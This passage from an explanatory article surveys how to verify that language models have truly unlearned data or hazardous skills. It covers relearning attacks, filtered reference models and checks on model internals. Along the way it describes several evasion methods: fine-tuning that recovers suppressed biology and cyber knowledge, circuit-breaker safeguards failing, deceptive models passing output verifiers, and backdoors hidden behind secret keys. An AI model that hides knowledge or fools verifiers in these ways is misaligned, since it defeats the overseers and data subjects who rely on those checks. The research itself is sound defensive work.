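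A reference model would score about 25% by guessing, so the newer method can exceed it by only a point or two on the biology questions. This is good evidence of removal, but only for this attack. The formula suggests that an attacker with a hundred times as many steps would also undo the low-variance changes. The paper argues that these changes would still be hard to reverse, because the attacker's gradients along those directions average out. It leaves jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards, to future work. The result also depends on how many directions the method removes. When it removed two instead of eight, accuracy on the biology questions returned to 36.7%.

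### Identical answers from different weights

Testing on held-out facts works for dates and names, but not for skills. Deeb and Roger acknowledge that programming ability would be hard to split into independent parts, because learning some of it helps with the rest. To test for a skill, the verifier needs a reference model that never had it, so that they can compare how fast the two models learn it.

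Lee and colleagues made this comparison for language and arithmetic in the experiment that showed an imitator relearning faster than the model it imitated. In the language version, the original model had 100 million weights and trained on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean. The reference model had the same design but trained only on the English. In the arithmetic version, both models had 300 million weights. The original learned all four operations, and the reference model learned only addition and subtraction.

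They then trained two students to copy the reference model. One student started from the original model's weights, and the other started from random weights. Both learned by minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$\sum_y p_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\log\frac{p_{\text{ref}}(y)}{p_{\text{student}}(y)}$$

where $y$ runs over the possible next tokens. The divergence is zero only if the student gives every token the same probability as the reference model does. The training text included both the material to keep and the material to forget, so the students also copied the reference model's ignorance of Korean or multiplication. In both versions the divergence fell almost to zero.

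Finally, Lee and colleagues fine-tuned both students and the reference model on the forgotten skill for 500 steps. They tried ten learning rates on each model and recorded the best result an attacker could have reached at each stage. At every learning rate, the student that started from the original weights relearned quickly, while the one that started from random weights relearned about as fast as the reference model.

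The comparison with the student that had random starting weights makes the result convincing. Both students learned from the same teacher and ended up with nearly the same outputs, so the difference in relearning speed must come from their starting weights.

A model with two weights shows how this can happen. Suppose it outputs $uvx$ for an input $x$. If $u=0$, the output is always 0, so no query can distinguish models with different values of $v$. Suppose we then train it to output 1 when $x=1$, with squared error and a step size of 0.05. The gradient for $u$ is $2(uv-1)v$. One step raises $u$ to 0.3 and the output to 0.9 if $v=3$, but raises $u$ to only 0.01 and the output to 0.001 if $v=0.1$.

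Lee and colleagues used small networks and whole skills, so the head start might be smaller for a handful of facts in a large model. They also mixed an unlearned model's weights with random noise before training the student, and the more of the old weights they replaced, the more slowly the skill returned. At the strongest setting, the student resisted relearning about as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data and took 60–80% as much computation. On Gemma-2-2B, a publicly released model, a milder version of the method lowered MMLU accuracy by 4.88%.

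### Large models that never saw the data

O'Brien and colleagues trained several much larger reference models from scratch, with and without documents related to biological threats. Each language model had 6.9 billion weights and was trained on 550 billion tokens. Their strictest filter used a list of keywords and removed 8.42% of the documents from the main stage of training. They saw no loss of unrelated abilities from filtering.

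O'Brien and colleagues then attacked the models with up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of threat-related biology text. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models with safeguards added after training. The researchers note that earlier safeguards of that kind consistently fail within several hundred steps.

Their attack with harmless text is a better test of removal because the text could not have taught the models the answers. They fine-tuned the models on Wikipedia articles unrelated to biological threats. The filtered models' scores on the biology questions did not change, but circuit breaking, a safeguard that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text, quickly stopped working. The knowledge must still have been in the weights of the models that relied on circuit breaking.

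The filtered models could answer questions about threats when the prompt included a passage with the answer, and no defence in the study withstood such passages combined with fine-tuning. This matters for safety, but it isn't evidence that the weights contain the knowledge, because a model can take an answer from its prompt without already knowing it.

A filtered model is a fair reference only for a model with the same design and, apart from the filtering, the same training. Few developers would train a second large model just to check the first. The filter also determines what the reference model lacks, and a document the filter misses can teach both models the same fact.

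Slow relearning doesn't always mean that a model has less knowledge. *DETER* measured how many tokens of medical text each model needed before it predicted such text as well as an unfiltered model did. Among models with about a billion weights, one trained on filtered data needed 0.10 million tokens. Applying RMU to that model raised the figure to 0.15 million. A third model, which also went through gradient ascent on some of the removed documents during pretraining, needed 2.09 million, about 20 times as many as with filtering alone.

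The third model can hardly contain 20 times less medical knowledge than a model that never trained on those documents, so the ascent seems to have made medicine harder to learn. Such a model easily satisfies the inequality, but the history claim is false because the removed documents helped shape its weights. An owner could also try to pass a relearning test by making the model hard to fine-tune without removing the knowledge. Deeb and Roger tested one method designed to do this and found that an attacker who tried enough learning rates recovered as much knowledge as from the original model.

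Recent comparisons with retrained models give mixed results. In *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026), models unlearned with gradient ascent or NPO quickly recovered TOFU answers. The paper's own method resisted recovery better, but not as well as retraining. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) fine-tuned unlearned models on a random tenth of the forget set and measured the length of the shortest prompt that made them reproduce an answer. A version of NPO that updates each weight matrix as a whole stayed close to the retrained model throughout, as the inequality requires, but the test covered only one attack with a small budget.

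### What output checks and internal checks miss

Lee and colleagues trained their imitator honestly, but a dishonest owner could deliberately produce answers that look like forgetting. Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, tested this with image classifiers on three sets of photographs. They submitted deceptive models to verifiers that examine accuracy, membership inference results or changes in output probabilities. The verifiers accepted 97.0% of them when the unlearning request covered a whole category, and 97.7% when it covered individual photographs. In every case, the original model's internal representations were unchanged.

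Zhou and colleagues propose comparing the original model's activations with the submitted model's instead. Their check tests whether the activations changed more on the forget set than on similar retained images. It was right in 98.9% of cases for whole categories and 94.9% for individual photographs, and it rejected more than 99% of the deceptive submissions. It also rejected most models that the researchers had only trained further on the forget set.

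These figures measure whether the check detects that an owner ran an unlearning method. Zhou and colleagues counted the check as correct when it accepted a model from any of the methods they tried, whether or not an attacker could have recovered the data. The deceptive submissions also targeted output checks, not this one. The check requires access to the original model and honest reporting of the activations, and Zhou and colleagues have not yet extended it to models that generate text.

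Internal change is weak evidence of removal. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) compared 12 unlearning methods by how much they altered the sensitivity of a model's loss to each weight. Methods with similar forgetting scores changed the models very differently. On Llama 3.1 8B, RMU changed this sensitivity by about 7% for WMDP's dangerous topics, while three other methods changed it by less than 0.1%. Yet almost all the cybersecurity facts that RMU had suppressed in the same model came back in the held-out test. Ataee and Triantafillou caution that such a shift does not prove removal.

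The distance between the old and new weights has a similar weakness. Siddiqui and colleagues found that models resist relearning better when unlearning moves their weights further, but *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that resistance depends on which weights move, not on how far they move overall. A verifier still has to attack the model, but can use internal measurements to decide where.

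### Attacks that nobody has tried

The left side of the inequality is a maximum over every attack in the class, but a verifier can try only some of them, so the best attack so far gives a lower bound on what an attacker could recover. If it recovers independent held-out facts, removal has failed, because a reference model could only have guessed them. If it recovers nothing, a stronger attack might still succeed. *REBEL* (2026) used an evolutionary search to improve its prompts and recovered knowledge that standard tests, including some based on relearning, had missed.

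Deeb and Roger describe one way their test could miss hidden knowledge. If an unlearning method hid each fact in a different part of the network, restoring some facts might not restore the others. The method would then pass the test even though every fact was still in the network.

For skills, even a finding that unlearning failed requires some care. A verifier who tunes an attack thoroughly on the unlearned model but barely on the reference model will exaggerate the gap between them. Lee and colleagues avoided this by trying the same ten learning rates on every model.

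A result from cryptography suggests that better attacks can't always reveal what a model's weights contain. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that a malicious trainer can add a backdoor, a hidden behaviour triggered with a secret key, to any classifier so that nobody could efficiently detect the change through queries alone. For certain models built on random features, an inspector could not efficiently detect the backdoor even with the weights and the training data. In that case, the trainer runs the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the algorithm's randomness.

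Both proofs assume, as is standard in cryptography, that certain problems are too hard for any realistic computer to solve. The stronger result covers only particular learning algorithms. Both results concern backdoors planted on purpose, so they don't imply that ordinary unlearning leaves knowledge hidden in the same way. They do mean that no efficient method of inspecting weights can be guaranteed to find everything a dishonest owner has hidden.

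A model with knowledge hidden behind a key passes the attack-relative standard if no attack within the budget can recover the knowledge without the key. That is reasonable as far as outsiders are concerned, since they are no better off than with a reference model. But the owner has the key and can still use the knowledge, and a person who asked the owner to forget their data would have little reason to accept that.

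### The European test for anonymous models

European regulators already use a standard based on what attackers could recover. The European Data Protection Board (2024), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, issued Opinion 28/2024 on when a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous. According to a legal summary, Mondaq's *EDPB Publishes Opinion on Personal Data Processing Relating to AI Model Development*, there must be an insignificant likelihood of extracting, directly or probabilistically, personal data about the people whose data went into the model, and an insignificant likelihood of obtaining such data through queries. Both likelihoods are judged by considering all the means that someone is reasonably likely to use. National authorities decide case by case whether a model is anonymous.

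The "means reasonably likely" to be used correspond to the attack class and the budget. Another summary, Mondaq's *Unwrapping the EDPB's Guidance on AI Models and Data Protection*, mentions membership inference as well as inversion attacks, which try to reconstruct training data from a model.

The main difference is that the Board's test has no reference model. A model retrained without the article about the shopkeeper's bankruptcy, but with the register entry, satisfies the inequality exactly because it is its own reference. It would still fail the Board's anonymity test, because anyone can get the shopkeeper's details by asking it.

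Conversely, a model could count as anonymous even though its developer had ignored a deletion request, if nobody could realistically extract any personal data from it. The Board's test therefore concerns a model's contents, not whether the developer carried out a deletion. The result can also change while the weights stay the same, because an attack that only a few specialists could run this year may be in a free software package next year.
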